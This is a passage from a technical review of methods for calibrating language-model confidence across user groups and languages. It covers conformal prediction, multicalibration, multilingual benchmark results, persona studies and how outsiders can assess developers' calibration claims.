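or about three percentage points. Realized coverage is below 90% for 45% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 5.5%. If a developer calibrates 20 languages on 100 questions each, about one of them will typically have realized coverage below 85%, although the theorem holds for all 20. With 1,000 questions per language, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

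A developer who wants a guarantee for the cutoff actually in use can choose a higher one. Using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st gives realized coverage of at least 90% for about 98% of calibration sets, but it raises average coverage to 95% and so makes the prediction sets larger. The calculation is the same as for certifying an error rate above a confidence threshold. At the 95% confidence level, this guarantee requires at least 29 questions per group, rather than nine.

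### Groups that overlap

A medical question in Portuguese belongs to two groups, which may have different cutoffs. Using the higher cutoff protects both groups, because the prediction set then includes everything that either group's cutoff would allow. But this makes the sets larger than necessary, especially for questions that belong to many groups.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès published a more precise method in 2023. The same researchers extended it to language models a year later (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*). The cutoff is now a weighted sum of features of the question, $g(X)=\Phi(X)^\top\beta$. If the features are group memberships, each group adds its own amount to the cutoff. The weights $\beta$ minimize the pinball loss, which for a score that exceeds the cutoff by $u$ is

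$$\ell(u)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,u & \text{if } u\ge 0,\\ \alpha\,|u| & \text{if } u<0.\end{cases}$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, a score above the cutoff adds nine times as much to the loss as a score equally far below it, so the best fit leaves about a tenth of the scores above the cutoff. Because each group has its own weight, this is also true within each group.

The new question must also be part of the fit, since otherwise the weights would suit the calibration questions better than the new one. Its right answer is unknown, so the method tries each candidate in turn. It refits the weights with that candidate's score included and keeps the candidate if its score is at or below the new cutoff. The fit treats the new question and the calibration questions alike, so the balance within each group extends to the new question. With $R$ for the right answer and $S(X)$ for the prediction set, the guarantee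 is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X)\big(\mathbf 1\{R\in S(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\Big]=0 \quad\text{for every } f(X)=\Phi(X)^\top\beta .$$

The equality requires a small random adjustment at the cutoff. Without it, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for every such nonnegative $f$.

A non-negative $f$ can be read as a reweighting that makes some questions more common and others rarer. Coverage is guaranteed after any reweighting that is a weighted sum of the chosen features, as long as the right answer to each question stays the same. The theorem gives no guarantee for other reweightings.

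Suppose the features are a constant and indicators for "Portuguese" and "medical", and the four combinations of language and topic are equally common. The guarantee then allows coverage of 80% on medical questions in Portuguese, 80% on non-medical questions in other languages, and 100% on the remaining two combinations. Coverage is 90% in each named group but, as with multicalibration, not necessarily in their intersection.

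Some ordinary changes in usage also fall outside the family. If Portuguese questions become three times as common and medical questions twice as common, independently of each other, the weights are 1 for questions that are neither, 2 for medical only, 3 for Portuguese only and 6 for both. No weighted sum of the three features gives these four weights, and coverage in the example falls to 88.3%. The guarantee would hold if the last weight were 4, because the weights would then equal 1, plus 1 for medical, plus 2 for Portuguese. The developer can cover both sets of weights by adding a feature for medical questions in Portuguese. But Cherian and colleagues warn that using many features can slow the computation and force the system to discard more of the model's output.

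### Filtering false claims

For long answers, Cherian and colleagues build on a filter that Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024. The filter splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a cutoff. For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim, then applies conformal prediction to these cutoffs.

Cherian and colleagues tested the filter on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, allowing up to three false claims in each. Coverage varied with the number of page views when the filter used a single cutoff, but it was accurate in every group when the filter used the conditional method with five groups based on page views. The filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

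Those results summarize 200 random splits of the data, but a deployed filter would use only one. Biographies of people whose pages had fewer than 100 views in a month made up 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of the 5,890 used for calibration. Realized coverage for this group would still vary by about three percentage points from one calibration set to another.

Meeting the guarantee can require removing most of the text. On medical questions, a filter that had to remove every false claim 90% of the time kept only 24% of claims on average. A scoring rule learned from the data raised this to 39%.

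The developer can instead lower the guaranteed probability for each answer until most of the text survives. For a question about the shingles vaccine, the 90% filter deleted almost everything, while a 63% guarantee preserved almost the entire answer. The probability $c(X)$ attached to each answer is then a form of confidence, and the theorem makes it calibrated in each group $G$ and each range of probabilities $I$:

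$$P\big(\text{no false claim}\mid c(X)\in I,\ X\in G\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[c(X)\mid c(X)\in I,\ X\in G\big].$$

This is group calibration to within the width of the range, except that it again averages over calibration sets. It also requires a feature for every combination of group and range. In a simulation with only a constant feature, the stated probabilities were unrelated to actual coverage, although the theorem still held for that feature.

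In the medical experiment, a claim counted as false if GPT-3.5-Turbo judged that a reference answer did not support it, and a language model had written some of the reference answers. The guarantee therefore applies to GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments rather than to whether the claims are medically true.

### What Conditional Factuality Control assumes

The 2024 experiments used models that are now old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but later work still uses the regression method. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, apply it to sets of sampled answers. A model answers the same question several times, a second model scores the answers, and the method keeps those that pass a cutoff, with the aim of including at least one right answer. The cutoff depends on features of the question, such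 as the average score of its sampled answers, used as a measure of difficulty.

Ye and colleagues describe this as conditional coverage, but their theorem covers only non-negative weighted sums of the chosen features. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the features were a constant, the difficulty and its square. The researchers reported coverage in five difficulty bins, which are not weighted sums of those features, so the theorem doesn't guarantee coverage in each bin. At a 95% target, coverage in the worst bin was about 88%, compared with 80% for a single cutoff. A cutoff learned from the same features without the conformal correction also reached 88%, so the improvement on this dataset came from adapting the cutoff to difficulty rather than from the correction, which the proof requires.

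The method also assumes that the sampled answers include a right one. If they do for only 70% of hard questions, no cutoff can achieve more than 70% coverage on those questions. In their simulations, Ye and colleagues give a question the worst possible score, 1, when none of its sampled answers is right. If the cutoff for that question is also 1, the question counts as covered in the proof, although every answer in the set is wrong. They avoid this error in their reported simulation results by checking the true labels.

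A second version of the method comes with a guarantee on realized coverage that holds for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of calibration sets. But the guarantee averages over all questions, so it doesn't apply to any particular group. Its proof also has a gap, because it takes the average coverage from the theorem for the method without a penalty. This version adds a penalty that shrinks the regression weights, and a theorem in Cherian and colleagues' paper shows that such a penalty can move coverage away from the target. In the simulations, $\delta$ was 0.90, so the theorem as written guarantees the target coverage for only 10% of calibration sets.

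The implementation can also depart from the proof. On TriviaQA, a trivia question dataset, the basic version shortened each set after applying the cutoff, a step that the theorem doesn't cover. At an 80% target, its overall coverage was 76.2% with the shortening and 79.6% without it.

### Binned confidence with a bound for every group

For ordinary confidence numbers, the developer can run histogram binning separately in each group, replacing each confidence with the observed accuracy of its bin. Manggala and colleagues (ICLR 2025) do this with at least $b$ calibration answers in each bin.

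With $N$ calibration answers in total, the new confidence is within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2N/(b\alpha)\big)}{2(b-1)}}+\nu$$

of the true accuracy, for every group and every confidence value at once, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The term $\nu$ allows for wrong grades and is zero if all grades are right. Unlike the basic conformal guarantee, this one applies to the calibration set actually drawn: for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of possible sets, all the groups are within the bound.

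With 20 groups, ten bins in each and $\alpha=0.1$, the bound requires 416 answers per bin, or about 83,000 in all, for an error of at most ten points. An error of at most five points requires about 332,000. A developer with less data can use fewer, coarser bins.

Manggala and colleagues formed their groups by converting each question and answer into 768 numbers and repeatedly splitting the resulting space into regions. They used 20% of the data to define the regions and a separate 60% to recalibrate, so the choice of groups didn't depend on the grades used for the guarantee. Each region contains similar texts, but it may not match any language or type of user.

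The researchers tested the method on two open-weight models, Mistral and Gemma, with exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They measured the average absolute calibration error across groups and confidence levels:

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original verbalized confidence | 0.53–0.64 |
| Binning that ignores groups | 0.35–0.39 |
| Binning within each group | 0.17–0.23 |
| Regression across groups, then binning within each group | 0.15–0.18 |

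The last method did best because its estimates for small groups also used data from the other groups. However, it replaces the grades with the regression's predictions, so $\nu$ includes the regression's error. This makes the guarantee less certain, because the theorem does not bound that error and the developer has to estimate it from additional graded answers.

Machine grades cause a similar problem. According to Manggala and colleagues, reaching a total error of 0.15 takes about 250 answers per bin if the grades are right, but more than 1,000 if $\nu=0.1$, where $\nu$ is a limit on the grader's average bias at each confidence level across all groups. A guarantee for each group requires that limit to hold within each group. A grader that scores Portuguese answers ten points too high and Spanish answers ten points too low could have no average bias, yet give both groups the wrong confidence.

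### Repeated corrections for overlapping groups

Separate binning doesn't work when groups overlap, because correcting one group can disturb another. The original algorithm for multicalibration instead finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest size-weighted squared gap, shifts those confidences by the gap, and repeats. Each correction, or patch, lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end. For a tolerance of $\alpha$, it takes fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds.

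*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applied the algorithm to four language models and six question sets. Its proofs concern the calibration data, and it cites standard results for extending them to new questions. The original algorithm fitted noise in small groups, as expected, since learning multicalibration can require a lot of data. On TruthfulQA its average Brier score was 0.305, worse than the 0.204 for ordinary binning without groups. A modified version scored 0.202 by patching wider ranges of confidence and stopping when performance on a separate validation set no longer improved. However, this version may stop before it reaches the multicalibration target.

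Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested these methods on demographic groups. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people, then split the biographies into more than 200,000 claims per model. They defined 77 groups by nationality, sex or gender, participation in professional sport, presence in the film database IMDb, the number of facts in the database Wikidata, and pairs of these attributes.

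Confidence scores that were well calibrated on average still had large errors in some groups. When confidence in Llama 2's claims was based on agreement among repeatedly generated biographies, Platt scaling reduced the root-mean-square calibration gap to about 1.5 percentage points overall, but the gap was still 24 points for people from Europe or the Middle East with few facts in Wikidata.

Liu and Wu then added a term for each group to the Platt regression, which cut that group's gap to 8 points. Fitting this regression makes the average confidence equal the average grade within every group in the calibration data. Gaps can remain at individual confidence levels, so this guarantee is weaker than multicalibration. The regression still reduced the gap more than patching did, which left 12 points.

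Group methods helped less with coverage. At a 90% target, patching the cutoffs reduced the coverage error from 3.2 to 1.4 points for people with many Wikidata facts and an IMDb entry. For people from Asia and the Pacific without an IMDb entry, the error rose from 2.7 to 4.0 points. Much of this could be noise. A group that made up 5% of the test set had only about 85 people, so even if its true coverage were exactly 90%, its measured coverage would be off by 2.6 points on average. On a smaller set of 683 people, the group methods did not improve coverage.

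The formal guarantees don't cover the study as it was run, for several reasons. Liu and Wu found the stopping rule from the theory too cautious and replaced it. They fitted the group-based quantile regression with single attributes but also evaluated it on pairs, and fitting with single attributes doesn't guarantee coverage for their intersections. Llama 2 7B graded the claims, including those it had written itself, against Wikipedia.

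### What the proofs take for granted

All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the calibration questions, apart from any reweighting the theorem allows. Detommaso and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't hold for prompts written to defeat the system. An ordinary change in users' questions or in the model can also invalidate it, as with any calibration result.

An outsider who has both the calibration questions and recent user questions can look for such changes without grading any answers. If a classifier can distinguish the two sets within a group, the questions have changed, but they may also have changed in ways the classifier misses. Usually, though, only the developer has the user questions. An outsider can check whether the model has changed by rerunning the calibration questions and comparing the results.

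The proofs also require correct grades, or a known limit on how wrong they are. Suppose a grader catches every answer with a false claim in English but only half of them in Swahili. If a filter is calibrated with this grader to 90% coverage in both languages, its true coverage is 90% in English and 80% in Swahili. Testing new answers with the same grader would still show 90% in both. An outsider can detect the problem by regrading a random sample of the calibration answers in each language, if the developer releases them.

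The system must also know which group each question belongs to. This is easy for answer length and harder for topic. Detommaso and colleagues had a language model assign questions to groups, then measured the results on the benchmark's true topics. The root-mean-square gap fell from about 36 to 9 points for law, but only from 30 to 25 for religion. If the assignment rule is public, an outsider can check it by labeling a sample of questions by hand. User groups are often unknown because a chatbot may have no record of a user's nationality or first language. The demographic groups in Liu and Wu's study describe the people in the biographies, not the people asking for them.

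Finally, the developer must fix the groups before seeing the calibration grades. Otherwise the developer could try many groupings and report the one that happened to look best. An outsider can't tell from the data alone whether this happened, and needs either a dated record of the groups or calibration answers collected after the developer published the groups. Ye and colleagues tried several sets of features on TriviaQA and reported the one with the best overall results, so those results may be somewhat optimistic.

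A proof applies only to the procedure it describes, even if an outsider has verified it. The deployed system may contain a programming error or an extra step, such as shortening the answer sets on TriviaQA. It also relies on one particular calibration set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. A test on fresh answers measures all of these effects together. The test still needs representative questions and independent grades, but it doesn't depend on how the developer built the system.

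For a group with a 90% target, about 250 fresh answers give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in coverage to 85%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A correct conformal procedure with 100 calibration answers gives coverage below 85% about one time in 18, so a failed test doesn't refute the conformal theorem. But users still get the lower coverage, and the developer should recalibrate with more data.

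## What have tests across languages and user groups found?

In published tests, language models' confidence is usually worse calibrated in other languages than in English and separates right answers from wrong ones less well. It is unclear how much of this difference arises because questions are harder for models in languages they handle less well. Much less is known about groups of people who share a language, such as dialect speakers or older users. Existing studies mostly ask the model questions about a group or tell it to answer as a member, which doesn't show how reliable its confidence is when people in that group use it.

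### Sixteen African languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. The main benchmark, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions per language, professionally translated from English. Grimbly gave each model every question four times, with the options in different positions. Ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families did better than chance, and most of the results below are averages over seven of them. Grimbly left out three models tuned for African languages because they did no better than chance even in English.

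Accuracy averaged 69% in English and 35% in the African languages, compared with 25% for guessing. Token-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Verbalized confidence ranked answers less well in both, at 0.71 and 0.54. The difference for token probabilities was similar on a second benchmark, which asks whether one sentence follows from another (0.78 and 0.58).

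Ranking matters when a system answers only the questions it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person. Grimbly calculated what share of the African-language questions each model could answer without exceeding its error rate on the full set of English questions. The average was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%), even though the English error rate was a lenient limit, at about 31%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for roughly half of the shortfall from 100%. The 7.6% is somewhat optimistic because Grimbly used the same answers to choose the confidence cutoff and to measure the errors above it. When confidence came from agreement among samples, the three models tested could not answer any questions without exceeding the English error rate.

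### Matching questions by difficulty

Confidence might be a weaker signal in African languages, or the questions might be harder for the models in those languages. In any language, confidence is often poor at separating right answers from wrong ones on hard questions. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.9 to easy questions and 0.5 to hard ones, and is right at those rates. With equal numbers of each, its AUROC is 0.74. On the hard questions alone, every confidence is the same, so the AUROC is 0.5.

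Grimbly scored the difficulty of each English question by how often 5,226 other models got it wrong, then compared the languages in several ways:

| English questions used | African minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 | −0.233 to −0.198 |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy matches African accuracy | +0.015 | −0.039 to +0.056 |
| All, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.001 | −0.048 to +0.057 |
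| All, compared within ten levels of English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.209 to −0.172 |

Matching accuracy nearly removes the gap because it leaves mostly hard English questions, where confidence also ranks English answers poorly. English AUROC is only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. Lower accuracy alone doesn't have this effect, since the gap stayed at about −0.22 when Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until accuracy matched.

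Most of the gap remains when the comparison is made within each level of difficulty. Distinguishing easy questions from hard ones then no longer improves the result for English confidence, but the easy questions are still included, and the models answer them much better in English. In the four easiest levels, accuracy was 46 to 56 percentage points lower in the African languages. The levels don't equalize difficulty across languages, because a question that is easy in English can be hard in Wolof. With other ways of scoring difficulty and weighting the levels, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained.

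Neither comparison can therefore show whether confidence would rank answers equally well on questions that are equally hard for the model in both languages. Grimbly recommends reporting the raw and adjusted gaps together. The raw gap is the relevant one for a Hausa speaker deciding whether to trust an answer, since she has to rely on the model as it performs in Hausa. The adjusted gaps are more useful to a developer looking for the cause. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap measured at equal English difficulty, so the language of the question explains at least some of it. Using a larger model widened the raw gap because accuracy rose much more in English than in the African languages.

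### Good calibration with poor ranking

Calibration was also worse in the African languages, but it was much easier to repair than ranking. The expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities averaged 0.43 in the African languages and 0.24 in English. In English, verbalized confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, but in the African languages its ECE was 0.56.

Grimbly then used half of the questions to fit Platt scaling separately for each model and language. On the other half, the ECE of token probabilities in African languages fell to about 0.05, roughly what a calibrated model would get by chance in a sample this size. But the share of questions the models could answer at the English error rate stayed at 7.5%, because Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the confidences. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model is well calibrated in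 Yoruba even though its confidence barely helps in choosing which Yoruba answers to trust.

The calibration comparison reverses when only the hardest English questions are used, and ECE is then 0.09 lower in the African languages than in English. This is weak evidence of better calibration in the African languages, because questions that most models get wrong include many that a given model answers confidently and incorrectly. Even a model that is calibrated on average tends to be overconfident on them.

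### Eight models in up to 122 languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested models from eight families on two human-translated benchmarks. They used 1,000 exam questions in each of 15 languages, and 400 reading-comprehension questions in each of 122 languages and language variants. Confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The results on the exam questions were:

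| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |

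All eight models had higher AUROC in English, and seven also had lower ECE. The ECE gap was small for Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages. On the reading questions, LLaMA3 tended to have worse Brier scores in languages with less text on the web. Its calibration was also worse outside English on open-ended general-knowledge questions, where ECE averaged 17.6% in English and 35.4% in other languages.

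Confidence scores with a low ECE sometimes did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. LLaMA3 had a lower ECE in Yoruba than in French (8.2% compared with 13.9%), but its AUROC was also lower (0.58 compared with 0.71), and it got only 27% of the Yoruba questions right.

Some of the numbers probably reflect problems other than miscalibration. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right and Qwen2.5 got 2% of the Yoruba ones, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so these models probably weren't choosing among the four options. LLaMA3's average confidence in Chinese was 23.2%, but the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1 must be at least 25%, so some probability must have gone to other tokens. This could explain part of the underconfidence that Zhou and colleagues report for LLaMA3 outside English.

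LLaMA3's reported ECE of 41.9% in Chinese is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Its average confidence and accuracy were both about 23%. Overconfidence and underconfidence could cancel in those averages, but an ECE of 0.42 implies a squared calibration error of at least $0.42^2\approx0.18$. The reported Brier score is 0.196, which would leave at most about 0.02 for variation in correctness among answers given the same confidence.

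The way researchers obtain confidence can matter as much as the language. Zhou and colleagues measured an English ECE of 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, which they call LLaMA3, while Grimbly measured 22% for the same model. Both used questions from the same original benchmark, but their selections and prompts differed. Zhou and colleagues showed the model eight worked examples first, while Grimbly showed none.

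### Confidence from earlier layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and token probabilities normally come from the last one. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the probability each earlier layer would give to the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier. They suggest that the last layers specialize in English, which would fit these results, but they did not test this directly.

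Zhou and colleagues' method, LACE, averages the layers that are better calibrated than the last one in each language. It reduced LLaMA3's average ECE from 22.4% to 6.0%, or to 3.1% with further recalibration. The same kind of recalibration reduced ECE only to 20.2% when applied to the last layer alone. But this comparison favors LACE, because Zhou and colleagues recalibrated LACE separately for each language and the last layer for all languages together. Grimbly reached about 5% by recalibrating the last layer separately for each language, so part of LACE's advantage may come from the separate fitting.

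Unlike Platt scaling, LACE can change how answers rank by confidence. It raised LLaMA3's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73 but left Aya's at 0.68.

### Confidence as readers understand it

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, gave 23 open-weight model variants the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Averaged over models and confidence signals, ECE was significantly lower in English than in every other language except French. Language was still associated with calibration after they controlled for accuracy. This suggests that lower accuracy does not explain the whole difference, although they did not match individual questions by difficulty. As in the African languages, token probabilities were better calibrated than stated percentages.

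The researchers also asked native speakers how much confidence they saw in sentences such as "I barely have any confidence in this." Seven to ten people per language gave a range of probabilities for each of 80 sentences. Japanese readers gave lower probabilities than others to sentences meant to express high confidence, while Italian and Hindi readers gave higher ones to those meant to express very low confidence. A model whose internal confidence is calibrated could therefore mislead readers when it puts that confidence into words.

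It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the readers, because GPT-5 mini wrote separate sentences for each language and the Japanese ones may have been more cautious. With so few readers, one or two unusual readers can also shift a language's average. Terranova and colleagues excluded readers whose ratings were far from the intended meaning, including three of the ten Hindi speakers. This may have removed some genuine disagreement.

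### What the samples can show about one language

All three studies found better average calibration in English, but their samples are big enough to detect only large differences between individual languages. With 1,000 questions, the calibration gap of one model in one language has a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish LLaMA3's gap in Japanese (+19.0 points) from its gap in English (+2.5), but not its gap in Spanish (+5.9) from its gap in Indonesian (+8.0). With 400 questions the margin is four to five points, and anyone ranking 122 languages would also have to allow for the number of comparisons. LLaMA3's English ECE of 4.6% is not far above the roughly 3% that a calibrated model could show by chance.

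The African results by language are even less certain. A share of 7.6% is about 38 of the 500 questions, and asking each one with its options in four different orders adds no new questions. With 38 independent answers, an error rate of 31% has a margin of about 15 points either way. Swahili had the highest share of answerable questions, about 20%, but such differences between languages are tentative. The average over all models and languages is more reliable, and its interval correctly comes from resampling whole questions.

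These benchmarks also consist of questions translated from English, which may not represent what Yoruba speakers ask, especially if they mix the two languages.

### Questions by a group, questions about it, and personas

Measuring how well a model is calibrated for a group of users requires questions that members of the group ask. Many studies instead use questions about the group, or a persona, which tells the model to answer as a member of the group would. Results from one kind of test may not hold for another.

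Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked three models from 2024 (Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o) to play people of different races, genders and ages. In each role, a model estimated how many of ten science questions it could answer correctly, and separately answered them. Accuracy hardly changed with the persona, but confidence did. Llama and Claude were underconfident in all the demographic roles, more so as women than as men. They were also more underconfident as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people between those ages. Differences were small for GPT-4o. The results for race are unclear, because the paper's introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, while its results show Llama more underconfident in that role.

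This experiment measures how a model portrays different people. A 60-year-old woman who asks a question doesn't normally tell the model to answer as a 60-year-old woman, so its confidence may not change in the same way.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, added one sentence about a patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to 2,364 medical exam questions and compared nine models' answers with and without it. The sentence was not meant to affect the diagnosis, although some of these traits may be statistically associated with particular conditions. Describing the patient as homosexual lowered accuracy by 7.2 points for OpenBioLLM-70B and 1.4 points for GPT-5.1. Describing the patient as heterosexual lowered it by 2.7 and 0.8 points, respectively.

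The "homosexual" sentence also raised the Brier score by 32% for OpenBioLLM-70B and 6% for GPT-5.1. Testoni and Calixto interpret this as worse calibration, but the Brier score can also rise because the model makes more mistakes. As a rough check, their published averages show that adding the sentence changed the gap between accuracy and average confidence by less than two points in eight of the nine models, because both fell by similar amounts. For OpenBioLLM-70B, the gap shrank from +2.5 to +0.8 points. The exception was GPT-4.1-mini, whose overconfidence grew from 13.1 to 16.0 points.

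This check could miss errors that cancel between confidence levels. The confidence measure also reflects how widely ten sampled answers were spread over the options, so it doesn't directly estimate the chance of being correct. If nine samples agree and one differs, the measure is 0.77 instead of 0.9.

Some combinations of traits had larger effects than either trait alone, which testing each trait separately would have missed. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the patient was described as both homosexual and Catholic, compared with 2.4 and 1.1 points when only one of these traits was mentioned.

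The available evidence on dialect is more indirect because it comes from labeling features of Indian English rather than answering questions that its speakers ask. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Its ECE was 0.063 on the 266 items in this task, compared with a median of 0.157 on similar tasks. With so few items in 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.08, so the result is consistent with good calibration.

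*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared how confident models were when rating tweets in African American English and Standard American English on positive and negative traits. These ratings have no correct answers, so they can't be used to measure calibration.

A literature search in December 2026 found no measurements of calibration on real users' own questions broken down by dialect, age or stated identity, so the existing evidence can't show whether confidence is equally reliable across these groups.

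### When group membership is wrong

An evaluator who has real users' questions may still have to guess who asked them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, found that several models treated writing style as evidence of the author's age, which led to wrong guesses. Three of the models were less accurate when they were more confident, so keeping only their most confident guesses would have made the age labels less accurate.

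Wrong labels mix the calibration gaps of different groups. Let $\lambda$ be the share of people recorded as members who really are members. If labeling mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors within each true group, the measured gap is

$$g_{\text{measured}}=\lambda\,g_{\text{members}}+(1-\lambda)\,g_{\text{others}}.$$

Suppose 20% of users speak a dialect, and the model is overconfident by ten points for them but calibrated for everyone else. A classifier recognizes 80% of the dialect speakers and wrongly includes 10% of the others. Only two-thirds of the people it labels as dialect speakers are labeled correctly, so the measured gap for that group is −6.7 points instead of −10. The comparison group includes the dialect speakers the classifier missed, so its gap is −0.5. The measured difference between the groups is therefore about six points.

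The same classifier does much worse with a rare group. If 2% of users speak the dialect, only 14% of the users it labels as speakers actually speak it, and a true gap of −10 points is measured as −1.4. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting it takes about 50 times as many answers from the labeled group as it would with correct labels. A test can therefore find no difference between the inferred groups even when there is a serious difference between the real ones.

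An evaluator can correct for the labeling errors, as with an imperfect judge, by solving the equation for the members' gap. The correction requires a sample of users whose membership is known, and it multiplies sampling error by about seven when $\lambda$ is 0.14.

Labeling mistakes can also make a gap look larger. Suppose half of the dialect speakers write in strong dialect and have a gap of −16 points, while the other half write almost standard English and have a gap of −4. The average is −10, but if a classifier recognizes only strong dialect, the measured gap would be −16. Asking users for their age or background avoids guessing it from style, but those who answer may ask the model different questions from those who don't.

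## How can a developer's claim of calibration across user groups be assessed?

An outsider can assess a developer's claim of calibration across user groups if the developer states exactly what the claim covers and shares the individual answers, confidences and grades. The claim also has to cover a limited number of named groups, each with enough graded answers to test calibration to the promised tolerance. Outsiders can seldom assess such claims now because model reports rarely include any calibration figures.

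### What developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the public reports on nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports included results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration figures, so none by language, age or any other user group. The review was illustrative rather than complete and doesn't cover models released since about May 2026.

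OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 is an earlier exception. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made calibration worse. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, later releases did not include calibration results.

In a related test for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked factual questions in 41 subjects, without letting the model look anything up, and graded each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1's net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, was 0.57. Anthropic (2026) used the same three grades in its October summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

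These results show how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined, but they don't include a confidence for each answer. Suppose two models each answer 70% of the questions correctly and 13% incorrectly, and decline the rest. Both have a net score of 0.57, and both are right on 84% of the questions they answer. If one has an average confidence of 0.84 in its answers and the other 0.99, the first has no overall calibration gap and the second is overconfident by 15 points. Anthropic's system card also notes that Claude's output quality varies by language, so even a calibration figure averaged over languages would be a poor guide to any one of them.

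Some uses of the word "calibration" in these documents do not concern probabilities attached to answers. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic uses it for how the model engages with potentially harmful requests, such as how early it raises concerns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a passage from a later card that describes Mythos 5.2 as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing research.

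Some developers do claim calibration in the usual sense. For example, TypeSafe AI's documentation describes Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, as calibrated. Kato reports that the documentation for one version also included examples of inconsistent probabilities. A question and its negation received probabilities that added up to 1.19. Another question received 0.22 when the user asked for a single probability, but "yes" received only 0.01 when the user offered a choice between yes and no. A later revision removed these examples.

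Contradictions on individual inputs don't refute calibration, but the developer has to specify how the user asks for the probability. In the second example, the same question can get 0.22 in one format and 0.01 in the other, so a test of one format gives no information about the other.

### Independent measurements

Outside researchers can measure calibration without the developer's help if the model states its confidence in words. For a benchmark called ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 four-option questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were spatial puzzles, a quarter were precise calculations, and a quarter asked for particular words from well-known texts. The rest were about facts that nobody could work out, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain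 day. A volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each. Some of the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
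| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

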